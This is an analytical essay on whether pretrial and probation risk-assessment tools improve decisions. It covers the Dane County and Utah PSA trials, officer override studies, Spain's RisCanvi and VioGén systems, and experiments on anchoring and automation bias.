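Equal crime rates do not show whether the printout helped commissioners pick the right people for cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They applied it to interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and describe the results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final results.

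In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond. Only the false negatives appear in court records (the selective labels problem), so the misclassification rate cannot be measured in either group.

Researchers can still measure the difference between the two rates. Suppose each group has 100 people, *s* of whom would stay out of trouble if everyone received a signature bond. Nobody knows *s*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences.

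| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 57 | 55 |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negatives) | 18 | 15 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 30 |
| Cash bail, would have had no new arrest (false positives) | *s* − 57 | *s* − 55 |
| All errors | *s* − 39 | *s* − 40 |

The number of false positives is *s* minus the number of people who stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. In this example *s* could be anything from 57 to 82, so the commissioners' error rate without the tool would range from 18% to 43%. Whatever *s* is, they make one fewer error with the tool.

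In symbols, let FN be the share of people who are false negatives and TN the share who receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble. The misclassification rate is FN + (*s* − TN). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes *s*:

difference = (FN with − FN without) − (TN with − TN without).

Everything on the right is in the court records. If a needless cash bail is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the second bracket is multiplied by ℓ. In the example, the tool prevents three false negatives and adds two false positives. It therefore comes out ahead if the two errors count equally, and behind if a false positive counts double. (The journal version of the paper has a sign the wrong way round in one step of this argument, but its final formula is correct.)

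D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the same answer follows from the number of people an agency releases and the number of those people who then get into trouble, both of which many agencies already track.

The cancellation works only if the printout affects people's conduct solely by changing whether they get a signature bond or cash bail. This may not hold in Dane County, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision, which the analysis leaves out. If commissioners who saw the printout ordered more check-ins, the same person might have behaved better on a signature bond in that group than in the other, in which case *s* would differ between the groups.

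The method also assumes that printouts in earlier cases did not affect later decisions. Commissioners who had read hundreds of printouts may have learned how the tool assesses risk and applied that knowledge in cases without one. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. The researchers used only each person's first arrest to make the assumption more plausible, but this does not rule out that kind of learning.

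### What commissioners did with the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues give the full breakdown of decisions in a 2024 manuscript of the paper.

| Tool's recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
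| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Commissioners' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they could not see it and in about 25% when they could. Only the differences in the second group were overrides in the strict sense, and most of these were more lenient than the recommendation. Commissioners who saw the recommendations rejected 48% of those for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond, whereas judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected about half of the lenient recommendations they received.

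By coincidence, exactly 705 people in each group received a signature bond, so the printout changed who had to pay but hardly changed how many people did. Because the number of signature bonds was the same, the tool could reduce errors only if fewer of those 705 people missed a hearing or were arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or the misclassification rate, whether they looked at missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests. The same was true for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. They also found no sign that seeing the recommendation made commissioners better at choosing when to reject it.

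### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decision, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. The records show whether a person got into trouble when the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner granted a signature bond, but not when the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner imposed cash bail.

The researchers could therefore only put limits on how the tool would have performed. A rough version of the calculation shows why these limits can still be informative. In 100 hearings without the printout, the tool was stricter than the commissioner in about 21 and milder in about 9. If one of the 21 people was later arrested for violence, the tool would have been right about that person and wrong about the other 20, so it would have made 19 more errors than the commissioner in those cases. Even if the tool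 was right in all 9 cases where it was milder, whose outcomes are unknown, it would still have made 10 more errors overall.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations produced substantially more false positives (needless cash bail) than the commissioners' decisions. For violent arrests, the tool's overall misclassification rate was also clearly higher. For other outcomes, the comparison depends more on how much weight a needless cash bail is given. For missed hearings, the commissioners were clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed hearing. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

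Much of this reflects how strict the county's grid was. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases, and commissioners imposed it in about 25%. Few people commit violent offences while awaiting trial, so a rule that imposes cash bail on more people will nearly always produce more false positives.

The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked for a decision with an explanation. It too imposed cash bail needlessly far more often than the commissioners did. The researchers did not tell it how rarely defendants offend, which may have made its decisions harsher. Llama 3 is also much less capable than current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

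Using the tool more selectively would not have helped much. The best rule the researchers found was to show commissioners the printout only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. They estimated that this would lower the misclassification rate for new arrests by about one percentage point. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), several of the same researchers used the trial's data to look for a better scoring and recommendation rule that was still simple enough for people to understand.

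### Why did the printout make no difference to crime?

The trial team offers two explanations, and Griffin and colleagues call both a best guess.

The first is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones well enough in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those rated high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those rated low risk. New arrests showed a similar pattern. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it leaves out people who stayed in jail throughout, and commissioners may have kept the most dangerous high scorers there. Closer supervision may also have improved the conduct of high scorers who got out.

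The second explanation is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of the people arrested would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would either stay out of trouble under both or get into trouble under both.

If the 5% figure is right, it could explain the result without the first explanation. Among people who scored 5, the printout led commissioners to move 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 changed their behaviour, the printout would have prevented less than one new offence per 100 people, an effect the trial could easily have missed. Even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime if commissioners used it only to change the bail.

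This is also a weakness of the misclassification rate, which counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would offend if released on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and offend anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that avoiding it would require stronger assumptions.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports a pattern that fits the second explanation. The judges who most often followed a tool's release recommendations freed more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the recidivism rate among all defendants assigned to each group was the same. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. The researchers conclude that the stricter judges could release more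 people without endangering the public. This evidence is weaker than a trial of the tool would be, because the judges also differed in where they worked and in their earlier careers.

If release decisions have little effect on crime, a tool could be more useful for reducing detention than for preventing offences. Dane County's tool was not well suited to reducing detention, because it pushed some people towards cash bail and others away from it.

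### Can this result and the bail override study both be right?

Dane County's commissioners made fewer errors than the tool, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges in another city did worse than their own tool. The two findings are compatible mainly because the researchers treated strictness differently.

In a made-up group of 100 people, 25 would be arrested again if they received a signature bond. The shares of people with cash bail, however, match those in Dane County.

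| Who decides | People given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool, as strict as the judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, as strict as the county's grid | 36 | 23 | 12 | 35 |

This tool ranks people slightly better than the judge does, so it makes fewer errors when both impose cash bail on the same number of people. It makes more errors than the judge when the county's grid extends cash bail to another 11 people, most of whom are harmless. Angelova and colleagues made the first kind of comparison by adjusting the tool to each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues made the second by using the recommendations as the county had set them. A county could fix the problem in the last row by changing its grid but not the scores.

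The tools also differed. The other city had built its tool for its own population, while the PSA uses the same formula everywhere. If the PSA ranked people by risk as poorly in Dane County as the missed-hearing figures suggest, it might have performed worse than the commissioners even if both had been equally strict.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. The bail study mainly counted missed hearings and new arrests together, and it compared release with detention, which prevents most misconduct while it lasts. The trial's researchers analysed each outcome separately and compared two forms of release, since many people given cash bail pay it and go home. The choice of outcome probably matters less than strictness, because judges in the bail study also did worse than the tool when the researchers counted only violent arrests.

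The commissioners may have had better information. Lawyers for both sides could take part in Dane County's hearings, whereas judges in the other city usually decided from paperwork before the hearing. A defendant such as Daniel would have had a better chance of making a Dane County commissioner aware of his hospital stay before the decision.

The trial tested whether showing people a recommendation improves their decisions, while the bail study tested whether following one would. A court whose judges mostly ignore a tool's recommendations could get no benefit from showing them, but still make better decisions if the judges followed them. A tool that outperforms most judges in one city could also do worse than the judges in another county.

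### Older reviews and a newer trial

The evidence on whether tools improve outcomes looked more encouraging before the Dane County results. In 2019, Viljoen and others pooled 22 observational studies. Such studies typically compare outcomes before and after an agency adopts a tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the review found lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and of reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If an agency had locked up 40% of people, the first ratio would mean a fall to about 30%. If 30% had reoffended, the second would mean a fall to about 27%.

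Viljoen and her colleagues rated the strength of this evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Other changes made around the same time as a tool's introduction can bias a study. Around the time Dane County introduced the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug tests, sent more text reminders about court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. A before-and-after estimate of the PSA's effect could have included the effects of all these changes. The trial avoided this problem because the changes applied to both groups.

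Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the trial's null result to mean that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That conclusion is fair for a printout that judges may ignore, but a trial of one tool in one county is a narrow basis for judging all risk assessment tools.

The Harvard lab has since run a larger trial in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse 9,855 first arrests from that trial in *Triage Score*. Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a short sworn statement from the police and any criminal record they chose to look up, plus the PSA in a random half of cases. Because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the same material, the judges could have had little information that the researchers lacked.

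Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than it. When the PSA recommended release without bail, Utah's judges imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases if they could not see the recommendation and about 72% if they could. Across all cases, the share of people released without bail rose from about 18% without the PSA to 24% with it. The paper's figures imply that about 16% of people in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

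Imai and colleagues do not say whether judges decide better with the PSA or without it, because the answer depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. In general, the more harm someone thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

They also argue that courts need a different kind of score. Among three people with the same 40% risk of a new arrest if released without bail, cash bail could stop one from offending, make no difference to another, and make the third more likely to offend. All three would get the same risk score, because it predicts only what happens without bail. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would also estimate how each person would behave under the alternatives. They have worked out how to evaluate such a score but have not built one.

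## Do probation and parole officers override well?

Most studies have found that probation and parole officers' overrides make risk levels less accurate, even though officers should be better placed than judges to correct a risk score. An officer interviews the person, checks the file and may supervise them for months, while a bail judge may have five minutes for a case. Officers' overrides should also be easier to assess than judges', because an officer is supposed to correct a forecast, not weigh punishment or deterrence.

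### How federal officers change a risk level

Suppose Martin and Sean both start federal supervision with a PCRA score of 5 out of 18, the top of the low-risk range. Martin has a conviction for a sexual offence, so his officer can use the policy override for sex offenders to move him straight to the highest level. Sean is in none of the four groups eligible for a policy override, but he has a drinking problem that worries his officer. The officer can give written reasons and use a discretionary override to raise him to low/moderate.

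*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the first PCRA assessments of 259,571 people between August 2012 and July 2017 and checked for new arrests over the following two years. Officers overrode the tool in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of those overrides raised the risk level.

| Type of override | Share of all people assessed | New arrest within two years | AUC before the override | AUC after |
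|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offenders | 4.8% | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other groups | 0.7% | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 10.6% | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Officers nearly always used overrides to rate people as riskier than their scores indicated. Yet people with overrides were rearrested less often than the supervised population as a whole, 18.9% of whom had a new arrest.

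The AUC figures cover only people with an override. Officers did not override the tool for the other nine-tenths of the caseload, so accuracy across everyone probably fell by much less. The figure of 0.51 for sex offenders is low partly because officers moved 93% of this group to the highest level. When almost everyone has the same level, most comparisons between a person who reoffended and one who did not are ties, so the AUC would be close to 0.5 even if all of these people belonged at that level.

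### Did the officers notice anything useful?

Cohen and colleagues also matched people who had an override with people who had none but were similar in PCRA scores, age, sex, race and district. Among people at the same final risk level, those with an override had nearly 60% lower odds of a new arrest.

This shows that a "high" from an officer means something different from a "high" from the tool. But the comparison is between someone like Martin, whom an officer raised from a score of 5, and people who mostly reached the same level by scoring 13 or more. Comparing people who started at the same level is a better way to find out whether officers noticed anything useful. The first column of figures below gives approximate arrest rates, implied by the paper's statistical model, for the matched people without overrides. The other columns cover people with discretionary overrides, which depend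 most on an officer's judgement.

| Risk level | Scored at this level and stayed there | Scored at this level, then moved by an officer | Moved to this level by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 17% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 37% | Too few people | 21.7% |

At each of the three lower risk levels, people whom officers moved up had slightly more arrests than similar people whom they didn't. The gaps are small and the matching is imperfect, but officers may have noticed some real warning signs. However, they raised people's risk levels far more than those signs justified. People raised to moderate had about an 18% chance of a new arrest, which is typical of the level below.

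One cause may be double-counting. The most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, which officers gave in 25% of the cases with a coded reason. Over half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as drug problems, criminal record and employment. If the tool has already added a point for Sean's drinking, an officer who raises his level because of his drinking counts it twice. Other reasons had little to do with risk. For example, some officers raised a person's level because a condition such as location monitoring would make the case more work.

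### Policy overrides are not really judgements

Officers were supposed to use policy overrides only where the score did not fit the person, but they applied the sex-offender rule almost automatically. The study's figures imply that about nine in ten people whose current conviction was for a sexual offence received some kind of override. The poor result for this group is therefore mainly evidence against the sex-offender rule. The smaller fall in AUC for discretionary overrides, from 0.67 to 0.63, is a better measure of officers' own judgement.

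Many officers defended the rule by saying that sex offenders could not be treated and that it was best to err on the side of caution. Some also believed that a general tool could not predict reoffending by this group. Later research by Cohen found that the PCRA could, and that many of these people had fewer new arrests than the average person on supervision. Federal policy now requires officers to wait for a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

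A probation service could reasonably object that Cohen and colleagues counted all new arrests equally, although a sexual assault does far more harm than shoplifting. They review a 2016 Canadian study that partly addresses this objection because it measured sexual reoffending separately. Officers had overridden the tool for 74% of 204 young people with sexual offences, always to a higher risk level, and the new levels predicted sexual reoffending less well than the original ones. But the sample was small, and an agency might still want to supervise someone closely because a new offence would be serious, even if it is unlikely. A separate supervision rule would make that reason clearer than recording the person as high risk.

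### Studies of other tools

Officers in Ontario, Canada, use a local version of the Level of Service tools. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override*, studied the records of 40,539 people there. Officers had overridden the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Override rates also varied with the person's gender, race and offence.

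The youth version of the tool gave a similar result. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found that officers overrode the tool for 10.8% of 1,259 young people, and that its predictions for this group fell to the level of chance. The group included only about 136 people, so this estimate of accuracy is imprecise. Officers were more likely to override the tool for younger people with a sexual or violent offence, and for those near the top of the moderate range.

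Overrides can reduce accuracy even when officers lower more risk levels than they raise. In another Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues review, officers lowered the risk level of 144 people and raised it for 93, and accuracy among those people fell. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where officers had overridden 7% of assessments, found a drop in accuracy too small to rule out chance.

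The broadest summary is *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), which covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. Where researchers had analysed overridden cases separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 0.638 to 0.711 before and 0.540 to 0.646 after. The review probably includes several of the studies above, so it is not an independent check on them.

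### Could supervision make a good override look wrong?

All of these studies have a possible flaw. A risk level usually determines how closely an officer supervises someone, and supervision may prevent crime. Suppose an officer sees that 100 people with low scores have a 17% chance of a new arrest rather than the 7% their scores imply. The officer raises their level, and the extra supervision prevents 10 of the 17 expected arrests. That leaves 7 arrests, the number the tool predicted, so the 100 correct overrides look like mistakes.

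Cohen and colleagues rejected this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. The equal rates are not evidence against it, because both figures count the same arrests by the same people, sorted into different groups, and would be equal however many crimes supervision had prevented.

A better reply is that supervision seems to prevent far less than the 59% of arrests it prevents in the example. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) estimated its effect in Pennsylvania, where LSI-R cutoffs alone determined how often people met their parole officer, by comparing people just above and just below each cutoff. Meeting once a month instead of every three months reduced recidivism by about 10%, but meeting twice a month instead of once increased it by about 5%. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it also cites a similar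 study in Washington State that found no effect at either of two cutoffs, and several randomised trials in which intensive probation did no better than ordinary probation.

The evidence from England and Wales is more favourable to supervision. Until 2015, people leaving prison after sentences of less than a year were not supervised. Parliament then required 12 months of supervision for those whose offence took place on or after 1 February that year. In *From Custody to Community*, Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre (2026) compared people who had offended just before and just after that date. Supervision reduced reoffending by 15% in the first four weeks and by 5.5% over three years. The early reduction was partly because officers sent some people back to prison for breaking the rules. The study compared supervision with no supervision, which is a bigger change than most overrides make.

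If closer supervision reduced arrests by 10%, adjusting for that effect would change the federal figures only slightly. People whom officers moved up from the low/moderate level had an arrest rate of 20.6%. Without the extra supervision, it would have been about 23%, still below the 27% typical of the moderate level. For people moved up from the low level, the rate would rise from 7.4% to about 8%, compared with about 17% at the next level.

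Comparing people at the same final level also helps, because they should have received similar supervision. At the highest level, 22% of the people officers had put there by discretionary override had a new arrest, compared with about 37% of those who were there because of their scores. Supervision could explain that gap only if it worked much better for the people officers had overridden.

That is possible, because officers may be good at choosing people who respond well to supervision. The average effect at a cutoff would not reveal it. An officer with this skill could prevent crime while making the risk levels less accurate, since a risk score doesn't predict who will benefit from supervision. But an officer who sees someone more often may also discover more offences, which would make a harsh override look more justified than it was.

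### Did harsh overrides prevent crime in Georgia?

A working paper from the US state of Georgia reports that officers do have this skill. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state department that supervised them. Georgia's tool gave each person a score from 1 to 10, which led to a recommendation of standard, high or specialised supervision. The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them, and lenient overrides were at least roughly as common as harsh ones, unlike in the federal system. (The paper's tables disagree about which kind numbered 941 and which 1,254.)

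| Recommended supervision | New arrest within three years if the officer followed it | After a harsh override | After a lenient override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

Assamidanov and Powell estimate that overrides to stricter supervision reduced the rearrest rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which recorded facts they adjusted for. They found no significant effect from overrides to more lenient supervision. They conclude that officers identified people who would benefit from stricter supervision and safely relaxed it for others.

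The design does not support the claim about harsh overrides. The paper compares parolees who received an override with those who did not, and these groups may differ in whatever ways led officers to override the tool. The paper says that Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, but it does not explain how or test whether the assignment was random. Random assignment would let researchers compare parolees whose officers often override the tool with those whose officers rarely do, much as other studies have compared strict and lenient judges, but the analysis does not do this.

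Restricting the study to people near the cutoffs doesn't solve this problem. Whether someone scores 5 or 6 may be close to chance, but an officer still chooses which of the people who score 5 to supervise more strictly.

Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge that the choice was not random, but they argue that officers would have picked people who were more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit must be larger than their estimate. That seems doubtful on their own data. Compared with people whose officers followed the tool, those with harsh overrides had fewer earlier arrests on average for felonies (5.1 against 5.6) and drug offences (1.3 against 1.9), and were about a year older. They also had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison. Officers seem to have responded to the seriousness of people's crimes, even though the number of earlier arrests pointed to a lower chance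 of reoffending.

Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated benefit from 8 points to 6. Unrecorded differences could account for some or all of the remaining benefit. The lowest estimate, about 5 points, also adjusts for what happened during supervision. An override can change those events, so adjusting for them may remove part of the override's effect.

The size of the claimed benefit is believable, since 5 to 8 points is a reduction of roughly 8 to 13%. But the pattern differs from Pennsylvania's, where only the step up from the lowest level of supervision helped, whereas in Georgia the gap was larger at the upper step. The two states' levels are not equivalent, so the difference is only weak evidence that something other than supervision contributed to Georgia's gaps.

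The result for lenient overrides comes from the same weak comparison, but it fits the other evidence that the intensity of supervision makes little difference to arrests. If that is right, officers could save staff time by relaxing supervision for many people near the cutoffs, even without any special skill in choosing them.

### Spanish staff rarely change the score

Two Spanish systems have much lower override rates. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about temporary leave and parole. Staff first answer ten questions about a prisoner. If the result is high, or the offence was violent, they complete a 43-item version that includes an interview. Validators, a group of about 100 staff, then decide whether the resulting risk level fits the information.

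Jordi Camps, a Catalan prison official, told the research group AlgorithmWatch that validators agreed with the tool in at least 95% of cases, according to *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He told the newspaper El País that staff changed only 1% of results, as Pascual (2021) reports in *RisCanvi*. Both figures are his estimates, not published counts. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing company Eticas, told Euronews that there was no internal data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions, as Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*.

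A low override rate does not necessarily mean that staff have little influence. They rate prisoners on traits such as impulsiveness and emotional instability, so someone who disagrees with a likely result could answer the questions differently, as some pretrial officers in Virginia did. Staff can also accept the risk level without letting it determine the decision. For example, a prisoner with a high score may still get leave, perhaps for a shorter time or with an electronic tag.

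Two audits reached different conclusions about RisCanvi, partly because they examined different things. Eticas, which had no inside access, interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. It found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability, and reported that many staff neither trusted it nor had training in how it worked. If so, their high rate of agreement with the tool is not a sign of confidence in it. RisCanvi's developer replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015.

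The Catalan government gave its own data to a second company, Dribia Data Research. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, and AUCs of 0.65 for general reoffending and 0.68 for violent reoffending, which are similar to those of other tools. However, the full version had rated only 19% of the people who went on to reoffend as high risk, mostly because officials set cutoffs that keep false positives low. Dribia recommended a machine learning model with new cutoffs, or at least a review of the existing ones. The report's error rates cover only the algorithm's output, not the procedures staff follow afterwards, so they cannot show whether the few changes staff made were good ones.

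Many assessments were also missing when they might have mattered. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because staff had not done one or because the last one had expired after six months.

When a woman reports partner violence, a police officer asks her a set of questions, and software called VioGén rates the risk that the man will attack her again at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, women rated at medium risk or higher have a right to police protection, and officers may raise the level but never lower it.

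Officers using VioGén leave the risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases, but this figure is less well established than its frequent repetition suggests. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, as do officials quoted in a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). These later sources may be repeating the 2014 figure.

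Eticas concluded that VioGén is in practice an automated system "with minimal and inconsistent human oversight", and that officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked. Eticas relied on interviews and reverse engineering because the Spanish government had not given it inside access, and it acknowledged that its sample was not representative. Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish researcher, blames automation bias for professionals' failure to use their own judgement with both VioGén and RisCanvi. That could be right, but officers may also accept a score because they checked it and agreed, or because they lack the time to justify a change. Raising a woman's risk level from low to medium also commits the police to protecting her, which takes staff.

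Leaving a low score unchanged can have severe consequences. Spain's Interior Ministry reported that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about how well the system worked.

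Those 55 deaths do not prove that officers ignored warning signs. If most women receive low ratings, many killings will occur among them even when the tool ranks women fairly well and officers check each score. An auditor would have to count how many of the 55 files contained evidence that should have led an officer to raise the rating, then check how often the same evidence appeared in a sample of files on low-rated women who came to no further harm.

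## Can people use a score well and notice when it is wrong?

Override records rarely show whether an officer who accepted a score had checked it first. Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers choose what people see and can compare judgements made with and without a score. A technical fault in an American child welfare system also let researchers study how trained staff responded to wrong scores.

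### Two ways a score can mislead

Anchoring happens when people start from a number and adjust it too little. Suppose a judge who read Daniel's file without a score would put his chance of a new arrest at 25%. The Calaveras grid implies 45% for someone with his score. A judge who saw the 45% first and then read the file just as carefully might settle on 37%, only because 45% was the starting point.

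Automation bias is a failure to check an automated system's output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. A judge with automation bias would accept the 45% without asking why Daniel missed his hearing.

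A judge can anchor on a score even after reading the whole file, whereas a judge with automation bias gives the file little weight. But if the tool predicts better than the judge does, the judge should move towards its score. To demonstrate a bias, a study therefore has to show that people move too far, or that they follow a score when the information in front of them shows it is wrong.

### Better with a score, but worse than the tool

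Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how members of the public use a pretrial score. They built a tool from the records of 47,141 released defendants, and the tool had a typical AUC of 0.67. They recruited 554 people online. Each person read 25 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimate.

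Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, calculated as 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of pretrial misconduct and o is 1 if the defendant committed misconduct and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicted 30% would score 0.91 if the defendant committed no misconduct and 0.51 if they did.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
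| False positive rate, with a cutoff of 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but only 24% of the people who saw it did better than the tool over their 25 cases, while 64% did worse. The differences in accuracy are also smaller than they may look. About 30% of defendants in the full data committed misconduct. If the rate was the same in the experiment, a participant who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly above the average for people who saw the tool's score.

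Participants had almost no chance of improving on the tool, because the profiles contained only the five facts it used plus the defendant's race and sex. The experiment therefore measured how much noise people add to a forecast and could not test whether they would notice something the tool had missed.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared average predictions about the same defendant:

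influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where t is the average prediction of people who saw the score, c is the average of those who did not, and r is the tool's estimate. In Daniel's example, this is (37 − 25) / (45 − 25), or 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61.

That result is consistent with both anchoring and sensible reliance on a useful forecast. If anything, participants relied on the tool too little, since they had no extra information to justify departing from it. They matched its estimate exactly in only 41% of predictions, which is hard to reconcile with widespread automation bias.

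Participants' own accounts are not clear evidence of anchoring either. Of the 156 who described their method, 79 started from the score and 58 formed their own view first. Both groups averaged 0.79, though we might expect a difference if the starting point mattered a great deal. The ten who said they simply copied the tool averaged 0.81. But participants chose their own methods, so this is not a proper test.

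### Racial differences in how people responded

When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence on their predictions was about 26% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was almost equal for the two groups.

The practical effect was small. In these cases, the score raised the average prediction by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. This 1.3-point gap was statistically significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, but not when they averaged the predictions about each defendant.

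A clearer racial difference appeared when participants departed from the tool's estimate. They raised it in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and lowered it in 29%, compared with 22% and 37% for white defendants. The defendant's race had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other facts. Participants gave extra weight to earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which were more common among Black defendants. The tool's estimate already included these facts, so participants were counting them twice, as federal probation officers seem to do when they override the PCRA.

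Participants also had trouble judging their own accuracy and the tool's. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. The second finding is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the first, because 25 cases are too few to judge a tool's accuracy well.

### Do specialists use a score better?

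*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared 541 members of the public, recruited online in Catalonia, with 68 students and professionals who know the field. The second group included data scientists, criminologists and prison staff who use RisCanvi at work.

Each person read 11 cases, described by 23 RisCanvi items, and estimated the risk of violent reoffending. Most then saw an estimate from a machine learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own. The researchers had altered the cases to protect prisoners' privacy and deliberately included some that the algorithm got wrong.

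The students and professionals had an average AUC of 0.64 before they saw the algorithm's estimate and 0.71 afterwards. In the first online round, the public began at 0.58 to 0.60. The algorithm alone reached 0.75 on the set of cases used in the later rounds, so the students and professionals still ranked people slightly less well than the algorithm did, even with its help.

People with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their predictions, compared with 26% for the public and 13% for data scientists. Prison professionals therefore seem no more stubborn than other people, at least when nothing is at stake.

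These figures are rough. Each person's AUC is based on only 11 cases, so it is imprecise, and few of the differences between people who saw the algorithm's estimate and those who did not were statistically significant. A separate group of 14 professionals started out less accurate than the other specialists, which Portela and colleagues attribute to noise. But small samples are common in this field. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi report 103 participants in their 2019 experiment on machine advice and bail, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*.

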